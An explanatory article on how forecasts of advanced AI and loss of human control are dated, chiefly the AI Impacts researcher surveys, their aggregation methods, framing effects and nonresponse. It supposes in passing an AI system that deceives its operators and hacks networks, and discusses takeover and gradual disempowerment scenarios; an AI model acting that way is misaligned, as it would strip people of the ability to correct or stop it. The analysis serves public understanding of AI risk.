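# Forecasts of when advanced AI could escape human control, and how their dates are derived

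## What a predicted takeover date refers to

For several decades, researchers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people, surpass them or escape their control. Some survey AI researchers, while others extend trends in computing power or fit equations to the growth of the world economy. Many of the resulting dates fall between 2042 and 2050. Most are estimates of when AI will reach a certain level of ability, and almost none are estimates of when it will take over, though the press often reports them that way. Knowing what AI will be able to do by some year is not enough to determine whether people will still be able to stop it.

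A recent headline on the Spanish-language news site ViveUSA promised the year in which AI "tomará el control" (will take control). The year was 2047. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, most of them at the research group AI Impacts, asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and the pooled answers reached a 50% chance in 2047. The headline is false, and the body of the article contradicts it. The article describes the result correctly, then adds that it does not mean AI will take control of the world on that date and that the survey does not predict when machines might rebel.

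In a separate question, the researchers asked how likely extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was, without specifying a year. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question, gives the median answer as 5%.

The Croatian newspaper 24sata went further in *Jezivo proročanstvo umjetne inteligencije*, which gives 2047 as the year in which AI will rule people. The article mixes the survey with a 2017 speech by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who predicted that within thirty years a single chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. Son's 2047 comes from adding a round thirty years to the date of his speech. The article also cites posts from a social network for chatbots that mention the same year. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers the same survey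 more accurately. It names roughly the right event, though "human-level" understates the survey's question, which was about machines that outperform people at everything.

### The events that forecasters date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work, but every forecaster sets a different test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines it as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander requires AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Under a loose enough test, the date has already passed. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a definition close to "as good as a well-trained person at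 a wide range of intellectual tasks", and 22.3% replied that AGI exists now, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but with definitions this varied, it is unsurprising when two AGI dates differ by twenty years.

The headline 2047 forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a harder test. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Physical tasks count, so a machine that can prove theorems but cannot wire a house does not qualify. HLMI arrives once machines can do all these tasks, even if nobody uses them to do so.

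The same survey also covered full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same as HLMI, yet the 50% year for FAOL was 2116, 69 years later. The instruction for both events was "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the time needed for deployment cannot explain the gap. This rules out Sarma and colleagues' description of FAOL as requiring economic deployment on top of capability, and ViveUSA's similar explanation that jobs would not vanish at once. Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know what explains it.

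Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. It is a higher threshold than HLMI, and the surveyed researchers did not assume that it would follow quickly. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. In popular use, it means the moment when AI surpasses human abilities and starts producing new versions of itself at a pace people would struggle to control. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it for a broader transformation of human life by machine intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity in an equation goes to infinity, so an economic growth model can have one without including any AI.

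All of these concern what machines can do or how fast things change, whereas loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape important outcomes. In a takeover, AI systems seize control. People could also give it away gradually, and David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, says this has begun: "we are handing over more and more power to it" (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A gradual handover would be hard to date even in hindsight, since there might be no particular day on which control passed.

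One reason not to read this list as a timetable, from AGI to HLMI to superintelligence to trouble, is that any capability takes time to spread. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three. Any harm that depends on AI running large parts of the economy can't happen until AI has spread that widely.

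A takeover could also come before HLMI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the AI Impacts announcement of the 2023 survey, objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody had observed HLMI or FAOL. The objection is logically sound. An AI system that can break into computer networks and deceive the people running it might be dangerous long before it can fold laundry, which HLMI also requires. The survey's wording strengthens the objection. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when dating HLMI. An AI takeover would presumably be such a disruption, so the 2047 figure assumes that no takeover happens first, which makes it an odd choice for the takeover year.

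HLMI is no deadline either. Machines could pass that threshold while people kept the ability to switch them off.

People who warn about loss of control often don't give a year. Tom Chivers of Semafor quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In that quote, Christiano names the event clearly but dates it only to the "very near term".

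### How a probability becomes a year

A careful forecaster usually estimates the probability that the event will have happened by each of several years, such as 2030 and 2040, rather than picking a single year. These estimates form a cumulative probability curve, which can never fall because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%.

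Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her median year is 2050. The remaining 20% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

Now someone asks for her median on the assumption that AGI does arrive by 2100. This is a conditional median. The futures without AGI by 2100 drop out, and each remaining probability grows in proportion:

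P(by year *t*, given arrival by 2100) = P(by year *t*) ÷ P(by 2100)

The new halfway point is where her original curve reaches 40%, half of 80%. If the curve is straight between 2040 and 2050, that happens in 2045. Her date is now five years earlier, although her views have not changed.

For unlikely events the difference is much larger than five years. Suppose a second forecaster thinks AI will probably never escape human control, and puts the chance at 2% by 2030, 5% by 2040 and 10% by 2100. Her curve does not reach 50% this century, so she has no median year before 2100. Her conditional median is 2040, when the curve reaches half of 10%. A newspaper could print "2040" as her date for the end of human control, even though she sees a 90% chance that AI will not escape it by 2100.

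This is close to the position of the typical researcher in the 2023 survey. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI, with no time limit on the question, has no median year for it, because their probability never reaches 50%.

Even when a forecast has a median, that median is only one point on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a writer could cite the earlier, more alarming date from the same study. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Kurzweil also gives 2045 for the singularity, but the match is a coincidence, and the two dates refer to different events at different levels of confidence.

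Some forecasts give only the probability of an event by a fixed date. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. This is a single point near the bottom of a curve of cumulative probability over time, and it doesn't imply that he expects extinction at the end of that decade.

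The date in a headline from the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), is harder to interpret. The article concerns a warning by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. 2030 would be a median year if the 50% applied to a definite event, but "risk to humanity" is not a definite event. The article's summary mentions threats to survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, and a person could reasonably expect the threat to livelihoods by 2030 while thinking the threat to survival very unlikely.

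### The mid-2040s cluster

The most widely circulated years come from a few sources. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 50% year had moved to 2042 for HLMI, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and stood at 2098 for FAOL. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 is older. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a growth model to the long history of world output and got a median of 2047 for the year in which output in the model goes to infinity.

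The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists, in a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It also questions superforecasters, generalists whose earlier forecasts were accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives conditional medians for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

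Other forecasts give much earlier dates. In April 2025, the research group AI Futures published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2027. The group moved its forecast to 2034 that December. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* calls the forecast a "doom timeline" but notes that the updated model gives no date for AI dominating humankind. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, also mention leaders of frontier AI laboratories who expect AGI within one to four years.

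| Year | Source | Event dated | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2042 | AI Impacts survey of December 2024, via Portfolio | HLMI is feasible (50% chance) | Pooled estimates from AI researchers |
| 2045 | Ray Kurzweil | Singularity, as a transformation of human life | Extension of trends in computing |
| 2047 | AI Impacts survey of October 2023, Grace and colleagues | HLMI is feasible (50% chance) | Pooled estimates from AI researchers |
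| 2047 | David Roodman | Economic output goes to infinity in a model (median) | Growth equation fitted to historical output |
| 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI exists (median, if it arrives before 2100) | Judgements of practised forecasters |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI exists (median, if it arrives before 2100) | Judgements of a specialist panel |
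| *Earlier dates* | | | |
| 2027–2030 | Some laboratory leaders, via Sarma and colleagues | AGI | Personal judgement |
| 2034 | Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (50% chance) | Personal judgement, partly from trends in task length |
| 2034 | AI Futures, via The Independent | Superintelligence | Model of AI progress |

No row has loss of control or takeover in the third column.

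Similar years in the table should not be taken for agreement, since the three entries for 2047 each date something different. If machines could do every task by that year, the AI researchers would have been right, but Roodman's economic singularity might still be far off.

The AI researchers and the experts also disagree by more than the eight years between 2042 and 2050 suggest, because their dates are for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AI as AGI when it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. HLMI requires roughly as much and includes all physical work too, so AGI by the institute's definition should come first, yet the experts' date for it is later than the researchers' date for HLMI. The experts' date is also a conditional median, and dropping the condition would push it later still.

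To interpret a date in the table or in a headline, a reader needs to know which event it refers to and how the year was derived from the data. The derivation matters even when the event is clear. A pooled survey can be wrong because the researchers were all influenced by the mood at the time they answered it. Roodman's 2047 date avoids that problem, but it depends on the economy continuing to follow an equation fitted to its past.

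## How a survey of AI researchers becomes a single year

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time. Grace and colleagues used the 2023 answers to calculate the year reported in headlines, 2047. They turned each respondent's answers into a curve, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable choices of method would have given different years, some decades later.

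### Who takes part

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those worked. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to opt in or out because of their views on AI risk. In a pilot, researchers offered $50 to take part responded at a much higher rate than those offered nothing, so the team offered $50 to everyone. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people had responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

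The team put most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the questionnaire to about 16 minutes, so each date is based on fewer people than that total. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 people and the FAOL date from 774.

The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warned that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses". Respondents had 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire, so most can't have spent more than a few minutes on when machines will outperform people at everything.

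### The question and its two formats

The HLMI question is about tasks, while the FAOL question is about jobs. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues first define what makes an occupation fully automatable, then ask when all occupations will be.

The instruction to assume undisrupted science comes only with the HLMI question. A respondent who expects a war to set AI research back by thirty years should leave that delay out of her HLMI date, but she has no instruction to leave it out of her FAOL date.

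Each respondent estimates three points on a probability curve. A random half of the respondents use the fixed-probabilities format, estimating how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half use the fixed-years format, estimating the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents keep the same format throughout. For the other milestones, the last interval is 50 years. An earlier survey used 40 for HLMI by mistake, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

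The format shouldn't matter. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years can say so in either. But people answer very differently, as the raw responses show in a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Fixed probabilities: chance of HLMI | Median answer | Fixed years: HLMI within | Median answer |
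|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The typical respondent answers twenty years when asked how long it will take for the probability to reach 50%, but answers 30% when asked for the probability at twenty years, and reaches 50% only at forty years. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. It has appeared in every survey in the series that Grace and colleagues have compared, always with later dates from the fixed-years format, in which respondents are given a number of years and asked for a probability. After the curve fitting described below, the 50% point in 2023 was 34 years away (2057) for the half of the sample given fixed years and 17 years away (2040) for the other half.

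Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. If they had used only one, the year in the headlines would have been either 2040 or 2057, depending on the format, even though both results came from the same population of researchers in the same month.

### From three answers to a curve

Some answers have to be corrected or removed before the calculation. In the 2023 survey, 206 participants gave probabilities that fell over time at least once. A cumulative probability can't fall, so Grace and colleagues dropped the 555 affected answers. When people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the team converted it, and they recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

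Next comes the curve. The gamma distribution is a family of probability distributions often used for waiting times. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers control it: a shape, which sets how the climb begins, and a scale, which stretches it over more or fewer years. For each respondent, a computer looks for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three points. "Closest" means that this sum is as small as possible:

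(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the respondent's probability for time t₁, and F(t₁) is the height of the fitted curve at that time. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through all three points, so the fit usually misses at least one slightly, and sometimes by a lot.

The team then averages the curves. For every future year, they add up all the respondents' fitted probabilities and divide by the number of respondents:

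average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

### Two people and a year neither of them believes

Take two invented respondents in 2023. Ana's median year for HLMI is 2035 and Ben's is 2080. Suppose that both have gamma curves with a shape of 2, for which the formula is simple:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

The scale θ has to be 7.15 years for Ana's curve to reach 50% after twelve years, and 33.96 years for Ben's to reach it after fifty-seven. The rest is arithmetic:

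| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 2047 | 85% | 16% | 50% |
| 2060 | 97% | 30% | 63% |
| 2080 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average crosses 50% in about 2047. Ana thinks HLMI will very probably arrive well before then, and Ben thinks it very probably won't. A newspaper that reported "experts expect 2047" would describe a belief neither of them holds.

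The crossing comes earlier than the midpoint between their medians, which would be 2057 or 2058. Ana's curve climbs steeply and is close to its ceiling before Ben's has risen much, so the average reaches 50% while Ben is still at 16%. How late the late forecasters are also has surprisingly little effect. If Ben changes his median from 2080 to 2200, the crossing moves only to about 2058.

One reason to average probabilities instead of years is that a few extreme answers can dominate an average of years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, according to Adamczewski. Among fewer than 400 respondents, three "never" answers, counted as 100 million years each, would be enough to produce that mean. In an average of probabilities, someone who answers "never" contributes a zero to every year.

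The zeros still lower the average at later dates. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the average can't exceed 80% for any year.

### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest survey's results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, according to the citation in *How It Could Go*, Globaia's web page mapping possible AI futures. The survey's 50% years are the earliest in the series for both questions.

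The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over one year, and later moved another five years earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two widely signed letters warned about AI, and governments around the world began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues list these events as background without claiming that they caused the thirteen-year change, but it's hard to think of a better explanation.

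Changes in the sample don't explain the jump. In 2022 the team invited only a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the larger 2023 sample included many researchers from venues new to the survey. But the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The mix of question formats doesn't explain the jump either. In 2023, even answers to the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. A significance test on answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, which both surveys asked, gave p = 0.0001.

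The researchers moved their date for machines being able to do everything thirteen years earlier, but their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the 50% dates for these moved one year earlier, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, a large part of the shift seems to have come from a changed impression of the distant future, and much less from changed expectations of what machines would do next.

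The FAOL series is more erratic. Its date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved by one year. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. If the two questions concern nearly the same event, the changes in at least one of these series had little to do with what happened in AI.

The larger sample in 2023 also gave the average curve a narrower confidence interval, but Grace and colleagues point out that the forecasts themselves had not converged. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of researchers like these, so it would shrink with more respondents even if they disagreed widely. Adamczewski drew a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves, and it covered almost the whole chart.

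### Why jobs come seventy years after tasks

A job is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too, or are very close to it. HLMI should therefore come at about the same time as FAOL, or later. Yet in every survey researchers have predicted that HLMI will come first, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024.

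Chance can't explain the gap, since the team assigns the questions at random and the gap has now appeared four times. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations.

One difference is that only the HLMI group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents in the FAOL group may be allowing for wars, bans or economic collapse. This probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the researchers expected disruptions large enough to delay AI by roughly seventy years. Nothing else in their answers suggests that they are that pessimistic about the future of science.

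The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents in the FAOL group date the automation of four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) before they date the automation of all labour. They also first name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, with 91 write-ins, followed by the sciences with 77, so many of these researchers apparently expect work like their own to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought in detail about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the words "every task".

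Respondents may also have assumed things the questions didn't say. After testing questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, the team thought people might picture physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Some respondents may also have answered the FAOL question with the year they expected machines to have actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility.

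An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, for instance by giving half of the FAOL group the instruction about undisrupted science. Without such an experiment, nobody can say which question better reflects what AI researchers believe, or whether they have a stable belief about this.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but the projections apply only to single research areas and assume steady progress, whereas most respondents said that progress in their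 area had sped up.

The HLMI answers also conflict with the survey's forecast for mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years after the survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task, which presumably includes mathematics. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so the published averages contradict each other even though no individual need have done so.

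### What happens when the analysis changes

Adamczewski reanalyzed the same 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024. He changed how he combined people's answers, the type of curve he used and how he treated the two questions. His combined result for the 50% year is 2073.

| Data and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
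| Both questions pooled, medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL figure for the original method is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept them apart and applied only his other changes, the 50% years were very close to the original ones. The 2073 date reflects a different decision about which answers to count, so citing it as a statistical correction of 2047 is a mistake.

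The argument for pooling is that the two questions are different wordings of one question, and there is no good reason to prefer the wording with the earlier date. There is also precedent, since the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, whose dates are 17 years apart. Adamczewski also worried about how readers use two separate results. Among the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cite the 2023 survey, he found seven that mentioned either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The news coverage that presented 2047 as the year of an AI takeover also used only the HLMI date.

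A pooled year between 2047 and 2116 is a poor description of what either group said. If some respondents to the FAOL question were dating the adoption of AI, the pooled figure mixes two events. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. The pooled year is useful mainly as a warning that an analyst can make the headline date 26 years later without changing any of the answers.

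Replacing means with medians, by contrast, hardly moves the 50% year but moves the ends of the curve a great deal. Under the original method, the curve's height in 2060 is the average of everyone's probability for that year, while under the median method it is the probability given by the person in the middle. In the early years, a minority of confident people pulls the mean up, so the median curve starts lower. In later years, a minority of doubters holds the mean down, and the median curve overtakes it. The two cross somewhere near the middle. In the last column of the table, the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before HLMI alone does under the original method, even though the pool includes all the pessimistic answers about jobs.

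Neither average describes the FAOL answers well. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, so very few of the researchers hold a view close to an average in the middle, just as with Ana and Ben. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it largely for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

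He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data, though, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single curve at exactly 0% or 100% determines the result for the whole group.

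The type of curve mattered least. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points, and the combined result hardly changed. This was despite some poor gamma fits. In one case, a respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He says he doesn't fully understand why they have so little effect, but most of the fits were acceptable.

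He mainly recommends that people stop quoting a single year. He would say that researchers think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) and likely by 2103 (80%), and he would show how much they disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys. Even if it also followed him in using medians for the December 2024 survey, the HLMI date would still be roughly comparable with the earlier ones, because using medians hardly changes the 50% year.

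### Who didn't answer

The most common complaint about the survey is that 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. Their answers could have changed the result. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If the nonrespondents would have given an average of 30% for the same year, the average for everyone invited would be 33%, and it would not reach 50% until well after 2047.

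A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did, and the team has tried to find out whether they do. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind. The median rate across 199 surveys in a 2003 analysis was 26%, but that analysis would predict only about 10% for a mailing list of more than 20,000 people, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons show that the response rate is no worse than that of similar surveys, but not that the respondents are representative.

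Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. The sample therefore leans towards less cited academics. But among respondents, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI date, so more answers from senior researchers would probably not have changed it much.

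Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. A sample balanced by region would therefore have produced a slightly earlier date.

None of this can detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same job, country and citation count. For example, researchers fascinated by the future of AI may be more likely to answer than those who find the subject silly. The best available evidence on that is the respondents' own account of their interest. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts can't make up much of the sample. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. But about 15% of the people who opened the survey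 closed it without answering anything.

In the *FAQ*, Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond, and that some sceptics deliberately don't take part. A tiny informal poll suggested that these sceptics might be as many as a tenth of the non-respondents. Her strongest test compares everyone's answers with those of people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The answers don't differ, but they are about the risk of extinction, and she doesn't report the same test for the HLMI date.

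Some critics suspect that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, got the answers they wanted. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. She adds that much of the money went toward reducing bias by paying respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce bias to satisfy the funders.

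### What AI researchers know about the future

Even if every invited researcher had answered, the respondents would be experts on AI, not on prediction. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly in their own fields. They also count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the results. If small changes in wording move the answers by decades, no single version of a question can precisely indicate when something will happen.

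One defence of the survey is that the average of many noisy guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses. Another is that people who work in AI are better placed to guess than almost anyone else. The first argument holds only if the respondents' errors are at least partly independent and cancel out, because an error they share stays in the average however many people are surveyed. The thirteen-year jump after ChatGPT suggests that AI researchers react together to the same news, and either the 2022 or the 2023 respondents must have been well off the mark as a group.

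The researchers also seem only partly aware of how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Another objection is that nobody has a sound technical basis for such dates, so it is wrong to ask for them. Grace answers in the *FAQ* that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or speed it up already relies on a guess about what the technology will do. She would rather have the openly stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated ones of whoever makes the decision. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says that people should treat them as "rough estimates" and do more careful analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

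## Surveys that ask about losing control

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. He asked them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie also asked how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence, but his published results give no year for a takeover.

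*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes these results as a forerunner of its own poll, and most surveys since have followed the same pattern. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do certain things, then say how likely a disaster is, usually without a date. A few surveys ask how likely the disaster is by a given year. A Swedish poll of the general public is unusual in asking when people will lose control.

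### The one-in-three chance of a bad outcome

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, ran their poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | 50% year for HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
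| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

(The years and the 30-year probabilities are medians. The last column adds the means for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".)

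Their definition of HLMI is easier to meet than the AI Impacts version. A machine qualifies if it can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so it doesn't have to work better or more cheaply than people, or be able to do every profession.

Müller and Bostrom summarise the 50% date as 2040–2050, which is also the range of the four group medians. The overall median of 2040 is due in large part to participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies and generally believed that researchers should work directly on general AI. The median in each of the other groups was 2048 or later.

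For the question about outcomes, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave no date for these effects, and the question set no deadline.

The "one in three" often quoted from this poll is the 31% in the bottom row, which is not a probability of takeover. It adds the mean probabilities respondents gave to two outcomes, 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for "extremely bad". An "on balance bad" outcome could be mass unemployment with people still in charge. The questionnaire described "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe, which is closer to what people fear from a takeover, although people could also cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI they still controlled. A minority of very worried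 respondents can also raise these means considerably. The most cited authors gave existential catastrophe 8% on average, and the Greek researchers gave it 6%.

The invitation may have put off some sceptics by saying that Bostrom would use the answers in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and got three more responses. The two from the most cited authors gave earlier dates for HLMI than was typical of that group, but three responses are too few to show whether the sample was biased.

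### Extinction and disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same question about long-run outcomes, with "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad one. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Between those two surveys, the respondents' forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Evidently the typical respondent did not think that reaching HLMI sooner made it more dangerous.

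In 2023, Grace and colleagues also gave each participant one of three questions that mention extinction directly.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Time limit | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI, assuming that HLMI is built | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
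| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

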